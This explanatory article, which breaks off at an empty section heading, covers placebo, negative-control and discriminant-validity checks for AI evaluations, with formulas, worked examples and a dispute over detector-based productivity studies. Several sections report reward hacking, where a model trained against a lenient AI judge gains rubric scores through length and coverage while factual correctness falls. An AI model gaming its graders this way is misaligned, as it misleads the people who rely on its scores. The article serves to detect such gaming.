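# Placebo and discriminant-validity checks in AI evaluation

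## What a placebo check is and why rising scores need one

A placebo check tests whether a rise in an AI system's score comes from the skill the evaluator wants to measure. The evaluator repeats the measurement under conditions where that skill should make no difference and sees whether the rise goes away. The name comes from drug trials, in which some patients take a pill without the active ingredient so that doctors can separate the effect of the drug from the effect of taking a pill. In AI evaluation, placebo checks are most needed for open-ended writing, such as medical advice, because there is no answer key and a second AI system often grades the responses.

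### A higher score for medical advice

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that scored well. The scores came from a judge, a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other systems. For each question, the judge had a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria, and decided whether the answer met each one. The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. An answer that meets criteria of weight 5 and 3 but misses one of weight 2 scores 8/10, or 0.8.

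The trained model's score rose sharply when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, but three stronger models, grading the same answers by the same rubrics, found much less improvement, and the scores they gave soon levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues also examined the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited from one checkpoint to the next. The three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these (by weight) early in training and 65% later. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the trained model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

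A better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, cut the rejected share to between 15% and 21%. Even then, strong judges rated the trained model above the untrained one when they graded with the rubric, but below it when they graded without one. The trained model improved mostly on completeness and on criteria that check whether an answer mentions a given thing, while its factual correctness, conciseness and relevance fell. Criteria of that kind were also associated with longer answers that made more claims, although this evidence is only correlational.

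If we know only that the score rose and the answers became longer and more polished, either better medical advice or a lenient judge could explain the rise. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their medical and science runs. They found that judges had accepted half of a two-part requirement, inferred a claim the answer never made, or given credit for a claim when the answer only covered the same topic.

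Longer answers can also score higher even when the grader isn't lenient about wording, because more text touches more criteria. *ConRub-Med* (2026), a study of training for medical question answering, compared binary scoring, where a criterion earns credit or nothing, with a three-state scheme that also deducts credit for incorrect content. Binary scoring produced higher training rewards (0.780–0.802 against 0.751–0.753) but, in a like-for-like comparison, a lower average on medical tests (49.26 against 51.51). One would expect this pattern if longer answers earned credit with unsupported content. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), which describes a medical model, reports that answers under rubric training tended to "cover everything", and adds a penalty for length.

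Still, length is only a possible explanation for rising scores. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), rubric training shortened medical answers to an average of about 364 tokens (word fragments), from 683 for the original model, though the paper notes that shorter answers do not rule out other shortcuts. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 21 judges, over roughly 541,000 judgments, that found a negligible bias towards wordy answers. In the paper's own measurements on five public sets of labelled data, a predictor that read only the surface form of paired items reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels. A judge with almost no length bias can therefore still score well partly because the test labels follow surface form.

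An evaluator can't separate these explanations from the score alone, but can do so with a second measurement. If the question was about kidney stones, the evaluator has the judge grade the answers from before and after training against a rubric for a question about childhood asthma. Better advice on kidney stones should earn no points on the asthma rubric. If the asthma score also rises after training, something other than knowledge of kidney stones is raising it, and is probably raising the kidney-stone score too.

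The construct is the quality or ability that the evaluator wants a score to measure, here the quality of medical advice. The target criteria, here the kidney-stone rubric, are those on which training should raise the score. Mismatched criteria, here the asthma rubric, belong to another question, domain or quality. A shared artefact is anything other than the target skill that raises both scores, such as length or polish. The specific effect is the gain that remains after removing the shared artefact, and estimating it requires a separate formula.

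### Two older traditions

Psychologists faced this problem first. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, observed that researchers typically validated a test by showing that it agreed with independent measures of the same trait, which is called convergent validity. They also required a test to be distinct from tests of other traits, which is called discriminant validity. Too high a correlation with those other tests counts against the test's validity.

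The George Washington Social Intelligence Test is a classic example of a test that failed a discriminant-validity check. In data from R. L. Thorndike (1936), three of its subtests (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states) correlated with one another at only .23 to .31. Each correlated more strongly, at .31 to .48, with the subtest of a mental alertness test that used a similar kind of task. The data therefore gave no grounds for treating social intelligence as a separate ability.

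Campbell and Fiske's explanation applies almost unchanged to AI judges. Every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, and both affect the score. One effect of the method is the halo, a grader's tendency to let one overall impression raise or lower the scores on every criterion. E. L. Thorndike had inferred it in 1920 from ratings of teachers, in which intelligence and quality of voice correlated at .63, far more than seemed reasonable. Campbell and Fiske argued that to separate the effects of trait and method, a researcher needs to measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one table.

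Epidemiologists use a similar check for a different reason. They often study people whose exposure nobody assigned, so a link between an exposure and a disease may come from some third factor. *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) borrows a practice from laboratory scientists, who rerun an experiment without its key ingredient or measure an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. Researchers expect no effect in such a comparison, called a negative control, so any effect they find points to a bias. For example, air pollution today cannot have caused yesterday's deaths. If a study nevertheless links the two, some other factor is producing that link, and it may also affect the link between pollution and later deaths.

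*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that a negative control in this tradition must meet. The cause under study must have no effect on it, and it must be open to the same biases as the main comparison. No test can verify the second condition, and researchers seldom justify assuming it. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers, of which 4.3% did so.

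The same requirement matters for AI judges. Suppose the evaluator grades the kidney-stone answers against a rubric for computer code. They will probably score zero before and after training, however polished they are, so the flat result can't show whether polish raises scores on the original rubric. A flat result can also come from too small a sample or from two biases that cancel out. Conversely, Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) caution in *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* that a biased control does not prove that the main result has the same bias.

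Strictly speaking, a placebo is different from a negative control. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, explain the difference with an imaginary experiment on whether caffeinated coffee raises blood pressure. Sitting quietly is a negative control because it should not change blood pressure. Decaffeinated coffee is a placebo condition because it keeps the form of the real condition but removes the part thought to cause the effect. Decaf may well raise blood pressure too, since fluid alone does so in some people, so the useful measure is the difference between the two coffees. Social scientists use "placebo test" more loosely, for analyses with a different outcome, treatment or population. A placebo check on an AI system can likewise use either a placebo condition or a negative control.

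The coffee experiment also needs a positive control, a comparison in which an effect is known to exist, such as giving people a drug that reliably raises blood pressure. If the readings stay flat even with the drug, flat readings elsewhere in the experiment are weak evidence of no effect. AI judges need a positive control too, since a judge that gave every answer the same grade would pass any negative control. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on slightly edited scientific claims, and human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. At settings that kept the judges stable, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the edits that left the correct verdict unchanged, which would be an excellent result on a negative control. But verdicts changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them.

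Discriminant validity usually concerns whether the people, models or answers that score high on one measure also score high on another. A placebo check instead looks at whether a particular course of training or prompt moved the placebo score as well. The two can give different results. If polish added five points to every answer after training, on both the target rubric and the mismatched one, the correlation between the two scores among those answers would not change, but both averages would be five points too high. Models good at mathematics may also tend to be good at law, so that the two scores correlate strongly, even though a particular course of training raises only the mathematics score. A table of correlations can show whether a judge separates its criteria at all, but it can't replace measuring the change.

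### Where the placebo can go

An evaluation has several parts, and the evaluator can put the placebo into any of them.

| Part | What the evaluator does | Likely source of a gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Grades the same answers against mismatched criteria | Length, polish or a halo |
| Answer | Gives the judge an irrelevant answer with the form of a good one | Credit for form without content |
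| Input | Replaces a relevant document or hint with irrelevant text of the same form | The extra text or its layout |
| Training signal | Trains the model with random rewards or mismatched data | The training process, apart from the information in the signal |
| Task | Tests the changed model on a task that should not benefit | A broad change, for instance in how the model formats its answers |

Mismatched criteria and unrelated tasks are negative controls on the outcome. The evaluator keeps the intervention unchanged, measures something it should not affect, and expects no gain. Hunter and colleagues describe a trial with the same logic, in which researchers sent educational text messages to children during school closures. Better numeracy scores might have meant only that the children were trying harder, so the researchers also set a question that mainly required effort. They found no substantial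 change on that question, which gave them better grounds for attributing the numeracy gain to learning.

Like decaffeinated coffee, irrelevant input and random rewards change the intervention itself, and they may raise the score. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models improved substantially even though the reward signal was spurious. Such a gain can be real, in that the model solves more problems, but it can't be credited to the information in the reward. An irrelevant answer instead tests the judge directly and needs no trained model.

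The evaluator also has to decide what counts as an artefact, which depends on what the score is for. Campbell and Fiske noted that a response habit one tester wants to exclude may be the trait another wants to measure. If a clinic wants advice that patients can read easily, clear layout is part of the construct, and a check that strips it out removes some of the real improvement. The same layout is an artefact if the clinic wants correct diagnoses. It is best to decide this, and how small a placebo gain must be to count as none, before seeing the results.

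### How often benchmark papers examine validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The papers came from leading conferences and were published between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts coded them against a common list of questions. In 53.4% of the papers, the authors presented evidence that their benchmark measures what they say it measures. This was not a strict standard, since they only had to address validity directly, and an argument that the tasks resemble real use could count.

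Only 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar abilities, which bears on convergent validity. The published list has no matching question about benchmarks for different abilities, so the review gives no rate for discriminant validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing scores. This is a particular problem for placebo checks, which depend on whether one gain is larger than another, and nobody can tell that without an estimate of the noise.

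Bean and colleagues recommend something close to a placebo check. Their checklist for benchmark authors includes controlling for unrelated tasks that may affect the results and assessing the effect of format requirements. Of the benchmarks, 21.1% required a specific output format that can itself be hard for a model, so a low score may reflect trouble with the format. They propose testing skills such as formatting separately.

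The percentages are somewhat rough. Two reviewers independently coded only 46 of the papers, with moderate agreement (a kappa of .524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside the conferences. The review also covers what authors wrote when they introduced a benchmark, and did not count how often researchers who later report a gain on one of these benchmarks run a placebo check.

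## Calculating the part of a gain that is specific to the target

The kidney-stone check gives two averages for each of its two rubrics, one from before training and one from after. The evaluator has to calculate the specific effect from the change on each rubric.

### The formula and its two assumptions

Let g be the amount by which the shared artefact raises the placebo score. The artefact may raise the target score by more or less than this, so write its effect there as k·g, where k is its relative strength on the target. Let t be the specific effect. Finally, let d be leakage, meaning any effect of the real improvement on the placebo score. Then:

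- target change = t + k·g
- placebo change = g + d

Subtracting the placebo change from the target change gives:

- difference = t + (k − 1)·g − d

The difference equals t if k = 1 and d = 0. In words, the artefact must add the same number of points to both scores, and better advice on kidney stones must earn nothing on the asthma rubric. (The two errors could also cancel, but nobody should count on that.)

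If k is above 1, subtraction leaves some of the artefact in and overstates the specific effect. Leakage understates the effect, because the evaluator subtracts part of the real improvement. This could happen if both rubrics reward telling the patient when to seek urgent care, or if a halo effect leads a judge impressed by the kidney-stone advice to score the asthma advice generously.

An evaluator who has some idea of k and d can solve for the specific effect:

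- t = target change − k·(placebo change − d)

*Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes* (Rohde and Hazlett, 2023) derives the same expression for observational studies, with m in place of k. Economists call the special case of simple subtraction difference-in-differences. To study a job-training programme, for example, they take the gap in earnings between participants and non-participants after the programme and subtract the gap before it. The earlier earnings are the placebo. The programme can't have changed them, so d = 0 is safe, but k = 1 is still an assumption.

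Rohde and Hazlett illustrate the danger with simulated data in which exercise lowers the risk of heart disease by 10 percentage points, but a hidden factor, socioeconomic status, makes it appear to raise the risk by 17 points. Their placebo is vitamin supplements, which have no effect on heart disease in the simulation. Subtracting the supplements' apparent effect from that of exercise reduces the estimate to +1 point, which removes most of the bias but leaves the wrong sign.

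They therefore advise against relying on a single value of k. A researcher can report the result across the range of values that seems defensible, or find the value at which the conclusion changes and ask whether anyone could reasonably believe k takes that value.

### An example with 200 prompts

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 200 prompts before and after training (the numbers are invented). The average target score rises from 0.48 to 0.60, a change of 0.12, and the average placebo score rises from 0.20 to 0.25, a change of 0.05. If the artefact raises both scores equally, the specific effect is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07. If the artefact is twice as strong on the target, the specific effect is 0.12 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.02. The specific effect is zero at k = 0.12/0.05 = 2.4, where k is the artefact's effect on the target divided by its effect on the placebo. A larger k would mean that the training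 made the advice itself worse.

| Relative strength k | Specific effect with no leakage | Specific effect if 0.02 of the placebo change is leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.045 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0.048 |

With that much leakage, the artefact moved the placebo score by only 0.03, and k would have to reach 4 for the specific effect to fall to zero.

The value of k matters much less when the placebo gain is close to zero. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested whether rewriting unclear rubric clauses makes a panel of five AI judges agree more. An editor model rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. The placebo condition applied the same kind of edits to an equal number of randomly chosen clauses. On SummEval, a collection of text summaries with expert ratings, agreement (where 1 is perfect) was 0.069 higher with the targeted edits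 than with the original rubric, and 0.074 higher than with the placebo edits. The placebo edits had therefore lowered agreement by about 0.005, so even k = 2 would only raise the specific effect from 0.074 to 0.079.

That gain was specific to the contested clauses, but the judges' agreement with the human experts did not detectably increase. It changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021).

### Floors, ceilings and different scales

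A score from 0 to 1 has less room to move near either end, so the same artefact rarely adds the same number of points to two scores with different starting values. This affects placebo checks because scores on mismatched criteria usually start low.

If polish multiplies the odds of meeting any criterion by a fixed factor, that factor is 4/3 in the example, where the placebo odds rise from 0.20/0.80 to 0.25/0.75. The same factor would lift the target score from 0.48 to about 0.55. On this assumption the artefact added 0.07 to the target, k is about 1.4, and the specific effect is a little under 0.05. If the placebo score had started at 0.02, the same polish would have raised it by less than 0.01, and k would be about 11. The rubric for computer code fails as a check because its score starts so low that polish barely changes it.

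When the target score is near its ceiling, k falls below 1. Suppose the target rises from 0.92 to 0.97 while the placebo rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The placebo's odds rose by a factor of 1.5, and the same factor would raise the target only to about 0.945. The specific effect is then about +0.025, with k around 0.25. Subtracting the full placebo gain would instead give −0.05, which would wrongly suggest that training did harm.

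Artefacts need not multiply odds. The calculation shows only that "the same strength on both scores" depends on the scale the evaluator uses to measure strength. It helps to pick mismatched criteria on which the untrained model scores well away from 0 and 1, and not far from its target score. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, concludes that the two versions are equally hard for the 12 models that were not at the floor. A model that fails nearly every puzzle in both languages would have similar scores in both, which would reveal little about the translation.

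The two scores are sometimes in different units, for example when the target is a share of rubric points and the placebo is a rating from 1 to 10. Rohde and Hazlett deal with this by measuring each bias relative to the spread of its own score. Suppose that, within each condition, scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 on the target and 0.10 on the placebo. An artefact that moves both by the same fraction of a standard deviation then moves the target twice as far in raw points (k = 2), which would cut the specific effect in the example to 0.02. Rescaling can still leave a large error. In the exercise simulation, it moved the estimate from +1 to −2, when the true value was −10.

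### When the placebo change is not significant

Now suppose the placebo score had risen by only 0.02, and the change varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error is 0.30/√200, or about 0.021, and the 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.06. The interval therefore includes a placebo change of 0.06, which is half of the target gain and would account for all of it at k = 2. Many papers would report only "no significant change on the placebo", because the interval also includes zero.

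The check would also often miss larger artefacts. With this much variation, a true placebo gain of 0.05 would come out significant in only about 65% of repetitions.

The average can change little even when many individual items change, because gains and losses cancel. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong and 8.5% went from wrong to right. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none included a limit, stated in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equal.

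An equivalence test requires such a statement. The evaluator first declares a margin, the largest placebo change that would be too small to matter. One test then asks whether the data rule out a change above the margin, and another whether they rule out a change below minus the margin. If both succeed at the 5% level, the evaluator may say that the placebo change is negligible. In practice this amounts to checking whether the 90% interval lies wholly inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.)

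In the example, an evaluator might believe that k is at most 2 and want at least half of the 0.12 gain to remain after the artefact is subtracted. The artefact can then add at most 0.06 to the target, so the margin on the placebo is 0.06/2 = 0.03. The 90% interval runs from about −0.015 to 0.055. The test fails because the interval extends above 0.03, but the interval also includes zero, so the evaluator has neither found an artefact nor ruled one out.

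More prompts would help. Singh plans sample sizes with the formula n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × SD / margin)², which gives 619 prompts here if the true placebo change is zero. This number is somewhat optimistic, because the 0.842 gives each of the two tests an 80% chance of success, but only about a 60% chance that both succeed. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 makes the overall chance 80% and raises the number to 857. If the true placebo change is 0.02, it is only 0.01 from the margin, and the evaluator would need more than 5,500 prompts.

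The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compares ways of routing text through the specialised parts of a language model, found 5 of 10 pairs of designs equivalent at a margin of 0.02 and all 10 at 0.03. *NOLLI* used a margin of 10 percentage points. Four of its models showed statistically significant differences between the languages, but these were at most 4.8 points, well inside the margin. A margin that wide may be reasonable for puzzle difficulty, but it would be far too wide in the 200-prompt example, where a placebo gain of 0.05 would count as negligible beside a target gain of 0.12.

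Researchers often base the margin on the noise in the ratings. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because that is about a fifth of a standard deviation. For a placebo check, the margin has to come from the size of the target gain and the largest plausible k, regardless of the noise.

### Resampling by prompt

The specific effect needs its own confidence interval. The same prompts appear before and after training, and the judge grades the same answers on both rubrics, so the four scores for each prompt should be analyzed together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends taking the difference on each question first and computing the standard error from those differences. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another, and taking differences removes that shared variation. For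 a typical comparison in Singh's collection of 1,707, the paired calculation required 1,855 items, while an unpaired one required 7,722.

The evaluator would subtract k times the placebo change from the target change for each prompt, then average over prompts. Suppose both changes have a standard deviation of 0.30 and correlate at 0.5. With k = 1, the specific effect is 0.07, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.11. With k = 2, it is 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The interval widens because a larger k also multiplies the noise in the placebo score. The interval starts to include zero when k is about 1.4, which is well below the break-even value of 2.4 and close to the value of k from the odds calculation.

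Bootstrapping gives such intervals without a formula. A program draws 200 prompts at random with replacement, keeps each drawn prompt's four scores together, recalculates the specific effect, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the recalculated effects. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages, but it is useful for ratios such as the break-even k.

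If prompts come in groups, the program should resample whole groups. Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked each question in six paraphrases, so he resampled whole questions. Most of the noise in Kaplan's measurements came from the models' variability, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

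### Showing that the check can detect something

A narrow interval around zero is weak evidence against an artefact if the measurement couldn't have detected one. Kaplan's study, which looks for changes in a model's behaviour after further training, gives an example. Kaplan trained two models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful, so the size of the intervention was known. One model's behaviour shifted steadily as the share grew. The other, which reasons step by step before it answers, looked no different from a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With its reasoning switched off, its behaviour also shifted steadily. An evaluator who had tested this model only in its usual setting, with a harmful share below 90%, would have reported no change.

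Kaplan also argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same. For example, a bias toward long answers doesn't distort the comparison if the answers stay equally long. The comparison still fails if the judge can't detect the change at all, but a positive control can reveal this.

Evaluators can run part of this test before they spend money on models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) simulated each main statistic twice, once with no effect and once with a planted effect of known size, to check whether the test detected an effect only in the second case.

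For a placebo check, a natural positive control is to make the answers from before training longer and more polished without adding medical content. Both scores should rise. If neither does, the judge probably ignores those features, and a flat placebo score gives no evidence about other kinds of artefact. If both do, the ratio of the two rises is a direct estimate of k, though training may produce a different mixture of artefacts from the one the evaluator added.

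An earlier study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), gives some reason for caution about effect sizes. As a control, it tested two shortcuts known to reduce answer quality, with predicted losses of 0.59 and 1.05 rating points. The measurement detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but they were about twice as large as predicted because the new run generated text differently and included harder material.

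### A dispute over a contaminated placebo

A 2026 dispute over language models and scientific productivity was about the values of k and d, although neither side used those letters. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, asked whether researchers submit more papers once they start writing with a language model. They could not observe adoption directly, so they ran a text detector over abstracts in three preprint repositories and dated each author's adoption to the first month with a flagged abstract. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN relative to that of similar non-adopters. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues warned that the design did not identify a causal effect and that the adoption date might itself depend on productivity.

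Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, argued that the dating rule produces a gain by itself. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, the chance of at least one flag in a month with n papers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.15, this chance is 15% for one paper and 48% for four, so the first flag tends to fall in a busy month. The months before it contain no flagged papers, so they tend to be quiet. The original study used the month just before the first flag as its baseline. If output varies randomly around a constant average (a Poisson distribution), the baseline month has only (1 − p) times the usual output, and a return to normal looks like a gain of −log(1 − p). With p = 0.15, this is 0.16 in log units, or about 18% more papers.

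In simulations with no true effect, a standard test found a positive effect 99.8% of the time under this dating rule, compared with 4.9% when adoption dates were random.

Renault and colleagues then rebuilt the arXiv analysis and ran it with placebos. They kept the dating rule but either replaced the detector or moved it to a period before ChatGPT existed.

| What triggered "adoption" | Average gain afterwards (log units) |
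|---|---|
| The language-model detector | 0.36 |
| The words "data", "paper" or "find" in the abstract | 0.37 |
| Random flags | 0.30 |
| The same detector, before ChatGPT | 0.11 |

Subtracting the gain for the random flags would leave 0.06, and subtracting the gain for the keywords would leave nothing. Renault and colleagues concluded only that this pattern is not distinctive evidence that language models affect productivity, not that they have no effect.

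The reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), disputes both assumptions behind subtraction. Productive authors are more likely to trigger any flag, even a random one. Authors the detector had classed as adopters therefore appeared in the placebo groups 1.3 to 1.5 times as often as expected by chance, and the pattern held among authors with similar earlier output. If adoption does raise output, including these authors adds some of the real effect to the placebo estimate, and this leakage makes the placebo overstate the artefact.

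The relative strength k was also wrong, because the artefact grows with the share of papers flagged. In the critics' own tests, randomly flagging 10%, 20% and 30% of papers produced gains of 0.16, 0.31 and 0.44. Kusumegi and colleagues randomly flagged papers at the detector's actual rate, 14.7%, and the detector's gain exceeded this placebo's by 0.119 (95% interval 0.068 to 0.169). With a stricter detector that flagged 5.4% of papers, the excess was 0.183 (0.121 to 0.244).

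The matched rate seems the stronger of the two replies. The contamination argument is incomplete because adopters in the placebo group inflate its gain only if adoption raises output, which is the question in dispute. The argument does show that a placebo gain as large as the real estimate can't prove the effect is zero. The critics' figures are compatible with some contamination, since their formula predicts gains of 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36 for the three random rates, less than they found in the real data. But authors who submit papers in bursts would also push the real gains above the formula's predictions.

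Kusumegi and colleagues added four designs meant to avoid the dating artefact. In one, they identified adopters from flags in 2023 and compared their output in early 2024 with early 2022. Their output rose by 17.3%, or 25.1% with the stricter detector, while the same comparison on pre-ChatGPT data gave changes of −0.9% and 0.0%. This design has no control group over the same years, so a general rise in submissions could explain some of the increase.

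Another study regressed authors' output on the average detector score of their papers in the previous quarter. The coefficient was 0.103 in the main data and −0.086 (p = 0.14) in data from before ChatGPT. The pre-ChatGPT null result is more informative than most because its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval with an upper limit of about 0.03, well below 0.103.

The detector may also be inaccurate. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) tested two text-based detectors and found severe errors, including papers flagged as AI-assisted that were published before language models were available. But better detection would not settle the dispute, because Renault and colleagues show that the dating artefact remains even with a perfect detector. Their comment has since appeared in *PNAS* with a further placebo that inverts the treatment, according to RITM, Renault's research centre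 at Université Paris-Saclay.

On the evidence so far, the dating rule probably accounts for a good part of the original estimate but not all of it. An excess of 0.119 is about 13% more papers, compared with the 36.2% first reported for arXiv, though the comparison is rough because the two analyses differ. Kusumegi and colleagues now defend the claim that the association exists and is positive, but not its original size. They also repeat that it may not be causal, since researchers who start using a language model may have been about to write more anyway.

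## Grading the same answers against mismatched criteria

Grading answers against rubrics written for other questions is usually the easiest placebo check to run on an AI judge, because it requires no new training and no new answers.

### The procedure

1. Save one answer per prompt from before training and one from after. These answers stay fixed throughout.
2. Pair each prompt with another prompt's rubric by a derangement, a reshuffling in which no item keeps its own partner. An ordinary shuffle leaves at least one prompt with its own rubric about 63% of the time. It is easier to shuffle the prompts once and give each one the rubric of the next prompt in the list, with the last taking the rubric of the first.
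3. Use the same foreign rubric for both answers to a prompt. Otherwise a difference in difficulty between two rubrics could pass for a gain.
4. Look for pairs that are too similar. A derangement can still match one kidney-stone question with another, and better advice would then earn points on the "wrong" rubric.
5. Give the judge the same instructions in both conditions, with nothing to mark the swapped rubrics as swapped.
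6. Grade both answers against both rubrics in random order, which gives four scores per prompt.
7. Calculate the change on the original rubrics and the change on the swapped ones, and combine them with the formula for the specific effect.

Moving the rubrics two places down the list instead of one gives a second derangement. Comparing results across a few derangements will show whether the finding depends on which answers happened to be paired with which rubrics.

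It is hard to hide the rubric swap from the judge because the question reveals it. If the judge is given a kidney-stone question with a list of asthma criteria, it may mark every criterion as unmet without reading the answer closely. If it is given the asthma question instead, the answer looks off-topic. The evaluator can leave the question out, but then has to leave it out when grading with the original rubrics too, so that only the rubric differs between the two conditions.

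Irrelevant labels can also sway a judge's verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) showed judges two answers from the same model with such labels attached. Under ordinary prompting, three of the five judges scored between 0.42 and 0.49 on a measure of how far verdicts moved towards the side the label favoured, where 0 means no movement. A heading such as "control rubric" could plausibly have a similar effect.

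The swapped rubrics should also be about the same size as the originals. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria it grades at the same time, even when the answer stays the same. Grading each criterion in a separate call avoids this but costs more.

A useful positive control is a set of answers that should do well on the swapped rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026), a study of automatically written rubrics, used a method that can produce them. To get bad answers to medical questions, it had a language model write answers that followed the rubrics of other, randomly chosen questions. These answers should score high when graded against the rubrics they were written to follow. If they don't, the judge is probably marking answers down because the rubric doesn't match the question,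 and the evaluator can learn very little from a flat placebo score.

### Four kinds of mismatch

The replacement criteria need not come from another question in the same field.

| Replacement criteria | Expected result | What the check can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another question's rubric (asthma for kidney stones) | No gain | Credit for length, polish or stock medical advice | Some criteria fit both questions |
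| Another domain's rubric (computer code) | No gain | Credit that hardly depends on content | Scores may start too near zero to move |
| An irrelevant quality (warmth, if training targeted accuracy) | No gain | A halo | Training may really have changed that quality |
| A reversed criterion (advises against a drug instead of for it) | The gain becomes a loss, or the other answer wins | A judge that ignores the criterion | An answer can fail both versions |

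A rubric from another question is the default choice, since it has the same style and a similar number of criteria. A rubric from another domain has less leakage, but it is also less likely to pick up the artefacts the evaluator is looking for. Having the judge rate an irrelevant quality, such as warmth, on a scale avoids this problem because few answers get the lowest possible score. However, it is hard to find a quality that training didn't change. Judges may also fail to distinguish between qualities, which a table of correlations among criteria can reveal.

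The evaluator expects the reversed criterion, unlike the others, to change the grades, so it works as a positive control and exposes a judge that gives every answer the same grade.

A judge could also ignore the rubric but still recognize good medical advice. Its scores would then rise by the same amount on both rubrics, and subtracting one gain from the other would give a specific effect of zero, even though the advice had improved. Before attributing the gain to an artefact, the evaluator needs to know whether the written criteria affect the judge's scores at all, so it makes sense to run the reversed criterion first.

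### Why swapped scores are often close to zero

Rubrics for open-ended questions mostly reward an answer for containing particular things. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria written for 500 prompts and found that criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight. Another 8.6% went to criteria that forbid something or require the judge to check whether something is true. If an answer about kidney stones is graded against a rubric about choosing a child's inhaler, it fails nearly everything in the first group because it doesn't name the right inhaler. It may pass some of the prohibitions because it doesn't recommend the wrong inhaler either. An answer that failed every criterion in the first group and passed every one in the second would score about 0.09.

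When the score is that low, any effect of polish is hard to detect, which is the floor effect described earlier. The score also combines criteria that reward content with criteria that prohibit things, and results on the two groups can move in opposite directions. On the original rubrics, the model trained by Mahmoud and colleagues improved from 27.6% to 42.5% on the content criteria but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the prohibitions. The evaluator should therefore report the swapped gain separately for each group, since a longer answer might earn undeserved credit for content and also break more prohibitions.

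Scores under a swapped rubric may not fall to the bottom of the scale. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls it "vacuous credit" when a judge scores a criterion highly even though the answer lacks the information or action the criterion requires. A swapped rubric should expose this well, because the answer lacks nearly all of the required content by design.

Swapping the criteria will miss lenient judging that depends on the topic. One error Mahmoud and colleagues catalogued was giving an answer credit for a claim when it only covered the same subject. A judge might credit a kidney-stone answer that mentions fluids vaguely with specific advice about fluids, but it won't credit that answer with specific advice about inhalers. The swapped score would stay flat, and the inflated gain would look genuine. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) uses a control that suits this case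 better. A model edits an answer as little as possible until it meets none of the criteria, while keeping it fluent and on topic, so any credit the edited answer still gets is undeserved.

An evaluator can also swap only part of the rubric, which makes the mismatch less conspicuous and moves the score away from the floor. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) makes a chosen share of a rubric's criteria vague or uncheckable and uses the intact rubric as the zero point. The same design would work for swapping criteria. With ten criteria, the evaluator could swap none, three, five and then all ten. If the criteria control the score, the gain should shrink in step with the share of target criteria removed.

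### Studies that have tried something similar

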